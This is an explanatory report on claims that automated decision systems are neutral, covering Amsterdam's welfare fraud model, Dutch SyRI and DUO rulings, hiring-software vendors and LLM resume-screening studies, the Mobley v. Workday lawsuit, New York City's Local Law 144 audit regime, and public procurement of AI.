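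Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the figures for the first model. The model wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch ones, a ratio of 1.3. The false positive rates, which count only applicants with nothing to investigate, were 43.9% and 25.9%, a ratio of 1.7. The first measure, which the city used, made the gap look smaller because only about 40% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data had nothing to investigate, compared with 53% of the Dutch. Even if the city had equalised that measure, non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate would still have been about 1.3 times as likely to be flagged as their Dutch counterparts.

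The city tried to correct the bias by reweighting the training data. Suppose past investigators marked 60 of 100 non-Western applications as worth investigating, and 40 of 100 Western ones. Counting each marked non-Western case as 50/60 of a case and each marked Western case as 50/40 gives each group a weighted total of 50 marked cases. The unmarked cases get the opposite adjustment. The model then trains on data in which both groups appear equally suspicious.

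On the earlier applications, reweighting removed most of the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. But the gap between parents and non-parents grew, as did the difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in how often a flag was wrong. When groups differ, no adjustment can satisfy every fairness measure at once, as the dispute over COMPAS showed. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that reweighting for one characteristic could leave combinations of characteristics, such as being a migrant woman, unprotected.

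### The welfare recipients' objections

The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's data protection officer approved the project, but the Participation Council, an advisory body of welfare recipients and their advocates, called in March 2022 for an end to the experiment. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's personal data was disproportionate. It also objected to the use of age and to the lack of democratic control, according to the city's project page on openresearch.amsterdam.

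The council's main point was that the city should not score applicants at all. The city treated the objection as a list of faults to fix, removed age and some other inputs, and went ahead. Elected city councillors learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin.

### What the pilot showed

Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023. The direction of the bias reversed:

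| | More often wrongly flagged, by nationality | More often wrongly flagged, by gender |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, before the pilot | Dutch | Women |
| First model, earlier applications | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, earlier applications | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women |

Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged in the pilot, but the sample was small enough that chance may have contributed to the gap. If the model had wrongly flagged 11% of 800 women and 9% of 800 men, for example, a gap that large would arise by chance almost one time in five. The same relative gap would be harder to attribute to chance if wrong flags were much more common. The city called its bias analysis inconclusive.

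Accounts of the model's accuracy also differ. The project page describes fewer false positives than under the old method but gives no figures. Lighthouse Reports, using results the city supplied, found that the number of investigations mostly rose and that the model was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. Lighthouse's account is more convincing because the training data offer a clear explanation for it. More than half the training cases were marked as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people, so the model was likely to flag too many. A higher threshold could have fixed the excess flags, but not the reversed bias.

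In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project because he could not rule out discrimination. It had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### Were the caseworkers any fairer?

Smart Check's designers had a good argument against ending the pilot, because Amsterdam's caseworkers were biased too. The city had tested them, which few agencies do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that ending the pilot meant going back to this biased process. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the existing system discriminated and added that the council had always said so.

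But the pilot did not show that the model was fairer. The model's errors fell on the same groups as the caseworkers' errors had. Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced the first human screening during the pilot, so the city had no caseworker results from the same months for comparison. The Pulitzer Center's article, however, describes a person reviewing each application in parallel. The project manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about another year of testing, which might have settled the question if caseworkers had screened the same applications independently. The city instead promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but had postponed it several times by 2025.

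### The SyRI judgment and later findings

The national government was much less open about SyRI (System Risk Indication), which combined personal data from several agencies to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Rotterdam's council debated SyRI's use in two districts in July 2019. The trade union federation FNV and the civil rights group Platform Burgerrechten (2021) recalled that debate in a letter asking the city to suspend its own risk profiling.

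Civil rights groups and FNV took the state to court over SyRI. The state refused to disclose the risk models, indicators or thresholds, arguing that people could use them to avoid detection. On 5 February 2020 the district court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found the safeguards too weak to justify the intrusion, because it could not verify how SyRI worked and the law did not require the government to tell people that it had processed their data. It said the secrecy made the risk of discrimination impossible to check, and it did not find that SyRI discriminated.

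The municipality of Nissewaard dropped its welfare fraud algorithm after an outside review by the research institute TNO found that the same input could produce different results, according to the Tweede Kamer (2021), the lower house of parliament. The algorithm therefore lacked consistency, which is the simplest meaning of "objective".

In November 2024 the Dutch data protection authority found that DUO, the agency that pays student grants, had used a discriminatory algorithm to choose which students to check for fraud. DUO gave higher risk scores to students on vocational courses, younger students and those living close to their parents, without adequately justifying these distinctions. Nationality and ethnicity were not inputs, but earlier research for the government had found that the checks fell disproportionately on students with a migration background.

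## Hiring software sold as free of bias

Companies that sell hiring software have emphasized fairness more than the Dutch agencies did, which defended their risk models mainly as efficient ways to find errors and fraud. The software scores job applicants on résumés, online games or recorded interviews, and employers use the scores to choose whom to consider further, so it can replace a recruiter's review of individual applicants.

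### What vendors promised employers

HireVue is an American company that sells video interviews and automated assessments. Its chief technology officer, Larsen (2018), wrote in *Hirevue Assessments and Preventing Algorithmic Bias* that traditional interviews suffered from bias and "tremendous inconsistency", and called HireVue's method "fairer, consistent, auditable, improvable, and inclusive".

Other vendors stressed that their software did not use personal characteristics such as gender. Pymetrics asked applicants to play online games that measured traits such as attention and willingness to take risks. Its co-founder Frida Polli said this made blind hiring possible, and Fortune (2019) reported that the platform collected no information on gender or ethnicity. Retorio, which analyses video interviews, described its models as "blind to age, gender, or skin color".

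Vendors often promised both fairness and less work for recruiters. Larsen (2018), in *Train, Validate, Re-train*, called HireVue's screening "both faster and fairer". On its page for employers, *The average job receives 250 applications*, pymetrics offered "objective, behavioral data that is free of bias" and greater efficiency through automated algorithms.

HireVue made both promises on a single page about its client Unilever, a consumer goods company that had been taking four to six months to sift 250,000 applications for 800 places. HireVue reported that its software could "filter up to 80% of the candidate pool", that recruiting time fell by 75%, and that the diversity of new hires rose by 16%. These are the vendor's own figures, and they do not show that the scoring made the hires more diverse. Unilever had also brought in other suppliers and interviews that candidates could record on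 a phone. The share of candidates who completed the process rose from 50% to 96%, and that alone could have changed the mix of applicants.

Employers saw such claims before they bought the software, so the claims may have persuaded some of them that they needed fewer people to read applications. But Unilever wanted to fix slow, paper-based recruitment and a weak appeal to young applicants. Speed and cost explain Unilever's change at least as well as fairness does.

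Some vendors' own data gave reason to doubt their fairness claims. The consultancy Aon advertised its hiring tests as "fair" and as having "no adverse impact", meaning no substantial disadvantage to any protected group. In May 2024 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to act against this marketing, which the ACLU's *In re Aon Consulting* (2024) calls false and deceptive. According to the ACLU's *Model Cards for gridChallenge ADEPT 15 and vidAssess* (2024), Aon had reported that non-white people scored lower on average on one of the tests, with the largest gap for Black test-takers. Such a gap makes an unqualified promise of no adverse impact hard to justify, though it does not prove adverse impact, which also depends on where the employer sets the pass mark.

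### How HireVue turned an interview into a score

For a custom assessment, HireVue first studied the job and chose a measure of success, such as sales, call times or performance reviews. Employees or applicants then recorded answers to a set of questions, and HireVue matched each recording to that person's result on the chosen measure. A machine-learning model looked for features of the interviews that correlated with good performance, including word choice, the meaning of statements and facial movements. HireVue said facial expressions contributed 10% to 30% of the score, according to *In re HireVue*, the privacy group EPIC's account of its complaint against the company.

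Before releasing a model, HireVue tested it for differences between groups. Larsen gives the example of a company whose best support staff tend to speak slowly. If slow speech is more common among men, the model may favour men, so HireVue would switch off that feature, retrain the model and test it again. This is a sensible way to find proxies, but it works only for traits HireVue has data on, and it often had none on applicants' religion or disability.

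Larsen insisted that the scores were decision support and that recruiters chose whom to interview, but in one arrangement that an auditor examined in 2020, the lowest-ranked applicants were rejected on their scores alone. The highest-ranked went on to an in-person interview, and a human reviewer considered those in the middle. In Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021), HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, said that only about 20% of customers used automated scoring, although it was becoming more popular. The rest had people review the videos.

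### The complaint and the audit

EPIC complained to the Federal Trade Commission on 6 November 2019, accusing HireVue of deception for denying that it used facial recognition while analysing applicants' faces. EPIC pointed out that the commission's definition of facial recognition includes software that infers emotions from a face, although many people take the term to mean only identifying someone. EPIC also called the system unfair because applicants could not see their scores or the factors behind them. This second charge is more serious for human oversight, because rejected applicants without that information have no basis for an appeal.

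HireVue then hired ORCAA, a consultancy led by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, a well-known critic of algorithms. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) concludes that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". ORCAA examined only ready-made assessments for early-career candidates, not the custom ones that predict performance in a particular job. It interviewed HireVue staff, a client and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates, and reviewed HireVue's documents. It did not look at the code or training data, according to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), although HireVue said it had not limited the auditors' access.

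ORCAA's test of accuracy was also narrow. It compared the software's scores with those that trained human reviewers would have given, or with the results of psychometric tests. Agreement with human reviewers can't support Larsen's claim that HireVue predicted job performance better than people did.

HireVue published the audit on 12 January 2021. In its press release, HireVue (2021) quoted the favourable conclusion and called the audited assessment "a representative use case". ORCAA, the auditor, had written that the assessment was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall". Lindsey Zuloaga, HireVue's chief data scientist, replied to critics that the assessment overlapped substantially with those most candidates took, and that the company had made the full report public. Both points may be fair, but people who read only the press release would not have known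 that ORCAA disagreed. Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of a bias-monitoring company, told The Markup that using the audit as marketing undermined "the legitimacy of the whole field".

After the audit, HireVue also reduced human review in the name of fairness. Its software had been setting aside about 5% of videos, those that were inaudible or contained too little speech, for a person to score. Minority candidates gave more very short answers, such as "I don't know", so the software set aside more of their videos. HireVue checked that its training data included enough short answers and then let the algorithm score them too. Removing human review of these answers closed the gap between groups in how often a person stepped in. ORCAA does not report whether reviewers had been scoring these candidates higher or lower than the algorithm would, so it is unclear whether the change helped them.

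### The end of facial analysis

On the day it published the audit, HireVue also announced that it had stopped using facial analysis in new assessments. It had made that change in early 2020, before the audit, and was removing the feature from older models as each came up for annual review. Zuloaga (2021), in *Industry leadership*, explained that software had improved so much at analysing language that facial data added little predictive power. Outside pressure probably mattered as well, since EPIC (2021) reported that HireVue acknowledged the public outcry.

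HireVue's more recent language is more careful. Its *AI Explainability Statement* (2025) describes balancing accurate measurement in the company's games against "minimizing scoring differences across demographic groups". HireVue thereby acknowledges that there are differences to minimise.

### Whether removing race and gender removes bias

Amazon found that a hiring model can still use proxies for gender after gender itself is removed. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) reported that the company's experimental résumé model marked down résumés containing the word "women's" and favoured verbs more common on men's résumés, such as "executed". Engineers neutralised terms like "women's" but could not be sure the model would not discriminate in other ways. Amazon had abandoned it by early 2017.

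In *Does AI Debias Recruitment?*, Drage and Mackereth (2022) think the problem is not limited to proxies. They used gender studies and critical race theory to study the marketing of HireVue, Retorio, myInterview and other vendors. In their view, vendors treat race and gender as labels that software can remove to reveal a neutral personality underneath. But people have long pictured the ideal candidate as white, male or both, and they interpret the same voice or expression differently depending on whose it is. Software that rates someone as "outgoing" applies a standard of how outgoing people look and speak, drawn from human judgments like these. Journalists found that Retorio's personality ratings could change with a candidate's clothes, and myInterview's with the language of the test.

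Pymetrics trained each model on at least 50 people already doing the job. If an employer had favoured one group when hiring those people, the model would still measure applicants against them, even with race and gender deleted from the inputs.

Drage and Mackereth show that leaving out race and gender cannot guarantee neutrality, but they do not show that any particular score is biased. They did not test any software, and they deliberately set aside the question of whether it discriminates. Much of their argument also applies to human interviewers, who judge voices and faces by the same standards.

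Recruiters do discriminate. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which Kline and colleagues sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to large American employers. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a response by 2.1 percentage points. A review of more than 140 studies in 30 countries found that racial and ethnic discrimination in hiring was widespread and had changed little over time. An employer that stops using the software therefore faces the same problem as Amsterdam, whose caseworkers were also biased.

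Software is also easier to test than a recruiter. An auditor can submit the same application thousands of times and change only the name, while a recruiter would soon notice. ORCAA similarly observed that documented models are easier to check than individual judgement. But the public rarely sees such checks. Gerchick et al. (2025) found public bias audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, even though New York City requires audits of some hiring tools. Testing is also harder if a vendor really collects no data on race, because it cannot then compare its results by race.

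### Pymetrics in real use

Pymetrics did collect such data from some applicants, which made an unusually large independent study possible. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records from December 2018 to December 2022, which cover 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Pymetrics could not edit or veto the research.

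Each model compared how an applicant played the games with how the employer's current staff had played them, and produced a score from 0 to 1. A score below 0.5 meant "do not recommend", which was the result for about 42% of applications. The average position received 2,404 applications, so a recruiter was unlikely to look again at the applicants it did not recommend.

The researchers applied the four-fifths rule, the usual American test for adverse impact:

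impact ratio = share of the group recommended / share of the most-recommended group recommended

A ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign if the gap is too large to attribute to chance. Across all positions combined, pymetrics passed. Its models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But when the researchers examined each position separately, about 11% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and these positions received 26% of all applications from Black people. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5% and 15%.

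Pooling results from several models can hide a failure in one of them. Suppose two jobs each attract 1,000 Black and 1,000 white applicants. The first job's model recommends 40% of the Black applicants and 60% of the white ones, a ratio of 0.67. The second job's model recommends 60% and 50%. Together they recommend 50% and 55%, a ratio of 0.91.

pymetrics (2023) told employers that "we proactively debias each of our algorithms". Researchers funded by the company had inspected seven models and confirmed that pymetrics constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. But checks before launch cannot allow for later changes in who applies, so a claim of neutrality based on them, or on company-wide averages, says little about a particular job.

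About 60% of applicants in the study did not report their race, and the researchers did not test whether the scores predicted good work. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, describes the tools as increasing racial bias, but the data cannot show an increase because no human screeners judged the same applicants.

The findings also show a drawback of consistency. Pymetrics reused a person's game results for 330 days, so one bad session could count against them at several employers. Among people who applied for four positions, 10% were recommended for none. If each position had independently turned away 42% of applicants, the share would have been about 3%. But in Kline and colleagues' experiment, rejections by different employers looked independent. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that shared software explains the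 difference. Kline and colleagues had made their fictitious applicants equally appealing, however, which weakens the comparison. Real applicants vary in ability, and human recruiters would also tend to reject the same weak ones. Still, when a shared model is wrong about someone, it repeats the mistake at every employer that uses it, and the study found 42 models used by more than one employer.

### Language models that read résumés

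Managers have also begun to ask general-purpose chatbots to judge applicants. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) tested 13 versions of eight AI platforms, first by submitting identical résumés under different names. Many versions treated some groups differently, but the fast version of Grok appeared to be among the least biased.

Webster then submitted résumés for the wrong jobs. For a human resources position, the fast version of ChatGPT gave the matching résumé 83 points out of 100, one from a bank's call-centre manager 61, and one from a finance manager 24. Grok gave the same three résumés 92, 92 and 89. It also gave 92 to a service worker who applied to be a finance director with a résumé full of irrelevant financial jargon. Webster calls this an "Illusion of Neutrality". A model that barely distinguishes between applicants will pass a bias test, so a low bias score means little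 without a test of competence.

Some models were not even consistent. When Webster repeatedly submitted one unchanged résumé to the slower version of Gemini, the standard deviation of its scores was almost 30% of the average. The experiment used only three main résumés, and its scores are out of date because newer models have replaced the free mid-2025 versions it tested. The method is still useful to an employer choosing a tool.

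In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) found a marked change between older and newer models. They gave 14 models real job advertisements and pairs of applicants who differed only in name, and asked whether to offer each applicant a telephone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs for race, and 13 of them judged 48,048 pairs for gender. The table gives the gaps for four models in percentage points. A positive number means the model favoured white or male names.

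| Model | White minus Black | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | −5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | No clear gap | No clear gap |

None of the models released since 2024 significantly favoured white or male names. Some treated names more equally on this test than the employers in Kline and colleagues' experiment did, which supports the vendors' case. Others favoured Black or female names, which is not neutral either. The evidence about older models is thin because the test included only one from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo.

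Keita and colleagues instead tested whether gender changed the salaries that models estimated, and their results were less reassuring. They gave five mostly older models 2,484 résumés in male and female versions, with the same work history, education and skills, and had each model estimate a salary in two recruiter roles, one ordinary and one senior. In all ten combinations of model and role, the male versions received higher estimates on average, by about 1% to 3%. Part of the gap came from stereotyped descriptions that the researchers had deliberately added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. With identical descriptions, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models in the ordinary role, but in only one of four in the senior role.

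A test of who gets an interview therefore cannot show that a model will be neutral about pay. Results for one version of a model also don't carry over to the next. In Gao and colleagues' race test, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white names, GPT-4o-mini slightly favoured Black names, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap. An employer whose vendor moved from one to the next would have needed a new audit each time.

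## Workday and New York City's hiring law

When hiring software rejects an applicant, its vendor can say that the employer made the decision, and the employer can say that its recruiters did. American law treats these answers inconsistently. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal lawsuit in California, a judge has ruled that a software company may be liable for discrimination even if its customers made the final decision. New York City's law on hiring software applies only if the software has a dominant role in the decision, so an employer can often avoid the law by saying that a person decides.

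### Derek Mobley's applications

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and process job applications. Someone who clicks on a job advertisement may arrive at a Workday page on the employer's website, create an account and upload a résumé. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs this way since 2017 and got none. He has a finance degree and has worked in IT support and customer service. He says the requirements for one of the jobs, at Hewlett Packard, matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor.

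Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers. He alleged that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability, partly because Workday had trained them on biased data. Four other people over 40 later said they had also sent hundreds of applications and got almost no interviews.

A long run of rejections is harder to attribute to chance if they all happened at the first screening. If every application has a 1% chance of leading to a job, about 37% of people who apply 100 times will not get one. But if 10% of applicants normally pass the first screening, fewer than one person in 30,000 would fail it 100 times by chance. Mobley alleges that he failed at the first screening every time. Even if he did, that would not prove discrimination, because a weak résumé could fail repeatedly for the same legitimate reason.

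Mobley also points to rejections that arrived in the middle of the night. He applied to Unum at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. The court accepted this as a sign of automation, but the inference still had to be tested against the evidence, according to *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), an article in the *Employee Relations Law Journal*. An instant rejection could come from Workday's AI or from a simple rule set by the employer, such as requiring a particular licence, and that difference became central to the case.

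### When a vendor acts for an employer

Workday asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the discrimination laws covered employers and employment agencies but not software vendors. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, because Mobley had found the jobs himself. It also dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination. But it let him argue that Workday, as an agent of its customers, was liable for disparate impact (also called adverse impact), which does not require intent to discriminate.

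Judge Rita Lin began with the laws' definition of an employer, which includes "any agent" of an employer. Other federal courts had held that a company becomes an agent when an employer delegates a traditional function to it, such as hiring. Rejecting applicants is part of hiring, and Lin found nothing in the laws that treats software differently from a person doing the same work. She cited an older case in which a company had calculated retirement benefits from mortality tables that led to higher payments for men. The court in that case had considered what the employer delegated, regardless of whether a clerk or a machine did the calculations.

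She also tested Workday's argument with a hypothetical case in which a vendor designs a tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers that use it don't know. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination, so if the vendor were not liable either, nobody would be.

The ruling does not make every software company an agent. If an employer sorts people by date of birth in a spreadsheet and discards everyone over 40, the company that made the spreadsheet has not helped to choose anyone. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools did help, by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. The complaint quoted a claim on Workday's website that the software could "reduce time to hire by automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". Vendors that advertise how much their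 software decides therefore make it easier to argue that they are agents.

Employers, by contrast, are tempted to blame the software. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that since 1 October 2026, Connecticut has barred them from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

### "Does not recommend"

Mobley next asked to invite other applicants over 40 to join his age claim through a collective action, which includes only people who choose to join. The proposed group consisted of people whom Workday had denied a recommendation. Workday replied that the group had no members because the company "does not recommend" applicants or screen them out. It added that employers can turn its AI features on or off, and can ignore them.

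In its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (16 May 2025), the court compared this position with Workday's other statements. On its website, the company promised "equitable, AI- and ML-driven job recommendations" (ML is machine learning). Workday had also explained during the case that its Candidate Skills Match tool uses AI to compare the skills in a job posting with those in an application. The tool then reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", unless the result is pending or it cannot produce a score.

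Lin thought an applicant rated "low" could count as having been denied a recommendation. Workday seemed to argue that its software could not recommend anyone because it could not reject anyone without some employer involvement. Lin replied that taking part in a decision includes more than making it automatically. Under this reasoning, proving that a recruiter made the final choice would not be enough to clear Workday.

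The order gave preliminary certification to a collective of people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since 24 September 2020. The collective includes only applicants whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened and did not recommend. The employer must also have received that result, unless Workday's software rejected the application automatically. The collective excludes anyone whom the software screened out using only the employer's own criteria, for the same reason that the spreadsheet company is not liable.

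Preliminary certification requires little proof. The court asks whether the allegations plausibly describe people in a similar position, and the only direct consequence is that those people receive notice of the case. Workday objected that Mobley and the four others had not been qualified for every job, had sometimes left signs of their age off their applications, and had received some interviews or offers. Lin left these objections for later in the case.

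### What 1.1 billion rejections establish

Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software during the period in question, and argued that notice could therefore invite hundreds of millions of people to sue. The court called this a rough estimate that ignored the limits on who could join.

The figure counts applications, not people. If applicants had an average of 20 rejections each, it would represent 55 million people, and those under 40 could not join the lawsuit. It also includes applications to employers that had not turned on the AI features, and applications that a recruiter read and rejected without any score. Even a count of applications that the AI had marked down would not show discrimination, because an employer with 100 applicants for one job must reject 99 of them, however fairly it chooses. Evidence of disparate impact would have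 to compare how often the tools favoured older and younger applicants.

### The case by December 2026

In July 2025, Workday asked the judge to remove some applicants from the collective, but Law360 reported that she refused. In March 2026, she rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants, according to HR Dive. She dismissed some claims under California law and one woman's disability claim, but let the plaintiffs revise them.

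Lin ruled again on 22 June 2026, this time on the revised claims, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood describe in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. She allowed the California claims to proceed because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designed and ran its tools from its headquarters in the state. She held that under California law Workday would be liable for its own conduct as an agent, whether or not its customers were also liable. She also allowed the disability claim, which alleged that hiring algorithms can use signs such as medical leave as proxies for illness.

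The judge rejected two additions because the plaintiffs had not obtained permission to make them, and she did not decide whether either had merit. One was a claim of discrimination against an Asian American applicant, and the other was a theory that Workday was liable as a direct employer because it used the same procedures to hire its own staff. In July the judge refused to let Workday appeal the age claim before the case ended, as Mealey's reported in *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

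More than 15,000 people have joined the collective. The plaintiffs also want to bring class actions over race, sex, age and disability, which could cover far more people. On 10 November 2026, Workday opposed those classes and asked the court to break up the collective. In filings quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), it called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It said that two companies had built the three features in dispute, that each customer configures them separately, and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people who joined. According to Mills, the hearing on breaking up the collective is set for 9 March 2027.

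The plaintiffs have not yet proved that Workday's AI rejected Mobley, that it disadvantaged applicants because of age, race, sex or disability, or that employers delegated their decisions to it. In ruling on Workday's liability, the court took the plaintiffs' allegations as true, as courts must at that stage. Workday's records could help settle whether its AI scored a particular applicant. The company confirmed in 2025 that it could look up the rating Candidate Skills Match had given someone if the customer consented.

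### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's council passed Local Law 144 in 2021 to make such tools visible before anyone had to sue, and the city began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, it was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

An employer that uses a covered tool to screen applicants or choose people for promotion must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor calculates impact ratios, like those in the pymetrics study, by sex and ethnic group. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants that it uses the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

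These duties are limited. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very poor result and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. The notice must explain how to request an alternative, but the employer need not provide one unless another law requires it, for example because of a disability. The audits do not cover age or disability, so a tool could have good audit results every year and still have the effect on older applicants that Mobley alleges.

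### How an employer stays outside the law

The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces it, has defined this phrase narrowly. As the law firm DLA Piper explains in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool is covered only if the employer does one of three things:

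- It relies on the tool's output alone.
- It gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- It uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person.

Suppose two employers use the same model. The first needs an audit because it gives the model's score more weight (40%) than a recruiter's opinion or a written test (30% each). The second gives all three equal weight, so it needs no audit as long as the score never overrules the other two. An applicant could be assessed by the same model at both companies but have the law's protection only at the first.

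The employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use of a scoring tool, and applicants have no formal way under the law to challenge that decision. A company can say that its recruiters give more weight to experience than to the score, even if they rarely depart from the score. If officials accept this claim of human oversight, the company avoids oversight by an outside auditor and the duty to notify applicants.

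### What students and state auditors found

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students acted as job seekers in late 2023 and searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have sent notices only to applicants, while the students did not apply for jobs. The sample also consisted largely of companies that hire Cornell University graduates. The researchers call the result "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell whether an employer with a missing report is breaking the law or is not subject to it.

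The researchers then wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Some employers stated on their websites that they did not rely solely on automated tools. That alone does not exempt them, because the law also covers tools that count for more than any other criterion. Another employer published an audit with a disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool.

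Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, the usual warning level. But employers with poor results have good reason to keep them private, because a published ratio could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit that costs much more than the city's fines. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. A later search by Gerchick et al. found 44 public reports, containing 116 audits, by November 2024.

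Enforcement did little to fill the gap. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's system "ineffective" after auditing its first two years. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department responsible. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, written by Timko and Schmidt for a consultancy that advises employers on the bias audits the law requires, reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

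All 32 companies had published an audit, so this check missed every employer that had decided the law did not apply to it. The department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but a complaint system that loses most calls would be unlikely to produce such evidence. The department accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Timko and Schmidt report that the department declined to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It cited limited resources.

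### Neutral when sold, human when challenged?

Critics could argue that companies in these cases promise neutrality when they sell a tool, then say a human was in control when someone tries to hold them responsible. Workday's record partly supports this. It advertised "equitable" recommendations, then told a court that it did not recommend anyone. But a company can consistently say that its tool is fair and that a person makes the final choice. Workday's statement that it made none of the decisions conflicts more directly with its promise to move or dispose of applications automatically, which was a claim of efficiency rather than neutrality.

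The timing also does not fit the pattern neatly. HireVue was already saying in 2018, before the complaint against it, that recruiters chose whom to interview. Vendors may emphasise human control from the start because customers want it. The court's quotations from Workday's website do not show what any particular employer relied on when it bought the software.

The evidence from New York is even weaker, because the vendors advertise fairness while the employers say the law does not apply. Some of the 23 employers may have used no scoring tool, or their recruiters may have read every application carefully. The survey did not test their answers, but it does show that the law gives employers a reason to describe their recruiters as important, whether or not they are.

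Workday's claim of human control can be tested against its customers' records, which could show how often recruiters opened applications rated "low" and how often they interviewed those applicants. If recruiters almost never opened these applications, employers would have had little real control over those rejections. If recruiters read them and still rejected most of the applicants, the low ratings might have been accurate, and the court would need to compare applicants of different ages with similar qualifications.

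## How neutrality claims enter public contracts

Governments, like employers, buy many of their decision systems from private companies. Officials' ability to check a system later depends largely on what they asked for when they bought it. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 19 employees of seven American cities about how they buy AI. Five of the cities had no capacity to develop their own.

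### From business case to renewal

A large purchase usually begins with a business case, in which officials define a problem and argue that a product would solve it. They then invite bids in a tender, score them, watch demonstrations by the best bidders and sign a contract. When it expires, they renew it or look for something else. At each stage officials can accept a claim of neutrality when they should run a test:

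| Stage | Claim officials may accept | Test that would check it |
|---|---|---|
| Business case | Software will make decisions more objective | Measure the errors in current decisions |
| Tender | The product is accurate and unbiased | Run each bidder's product on the agency's past cases |
| Contract | The vendor monitors the product for bias | Have the agency or an outside auditor test it regularly |
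| Renewal | Nobody has reported a serious problem | Compare error rates across groups and count successful appeals |

Accenture's promises to Rotterdam are an example of neutrality claims made at the sales stage. A government can also remove case review directly through its tender, as Michigan did by asking for full automation.

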